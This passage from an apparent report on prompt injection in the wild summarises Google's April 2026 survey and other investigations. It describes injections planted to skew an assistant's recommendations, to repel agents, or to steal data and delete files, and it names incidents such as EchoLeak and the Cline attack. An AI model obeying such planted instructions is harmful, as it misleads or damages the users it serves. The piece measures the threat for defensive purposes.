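Google ran a similar search and published the results in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to win recommendations, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but they looked like experiments. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the starting number could have been very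 small.

None of these three investigations identified a victim, although injection has caused harm elsewhere, most clearly in the February 2026 attack on Cline. The counts could also be missing many cases. The two web searches did not cover email, which is how EchoLeak, ReLeak and the attack on Codex reached their targets, and Microsoft's email search covered only links. Victims may also be hard to identify, because a person who buys the wrong software after reading a planted recommendation will probably never learn that it was planted.

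Most of the injections in real use try to influence what an assistant writes, a kind of attack that Microsoft's AI table ranks lowest. With so little proven harm, that ranking is reasonable for now. Data theft is rare, perhaps because thieves have easier ways to steal or because vendors have closed enough channels to discourage them. The counts are consistent with both explanations. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated, because assistants can now do more for whoever controls them and attackers have begun to automate their work.
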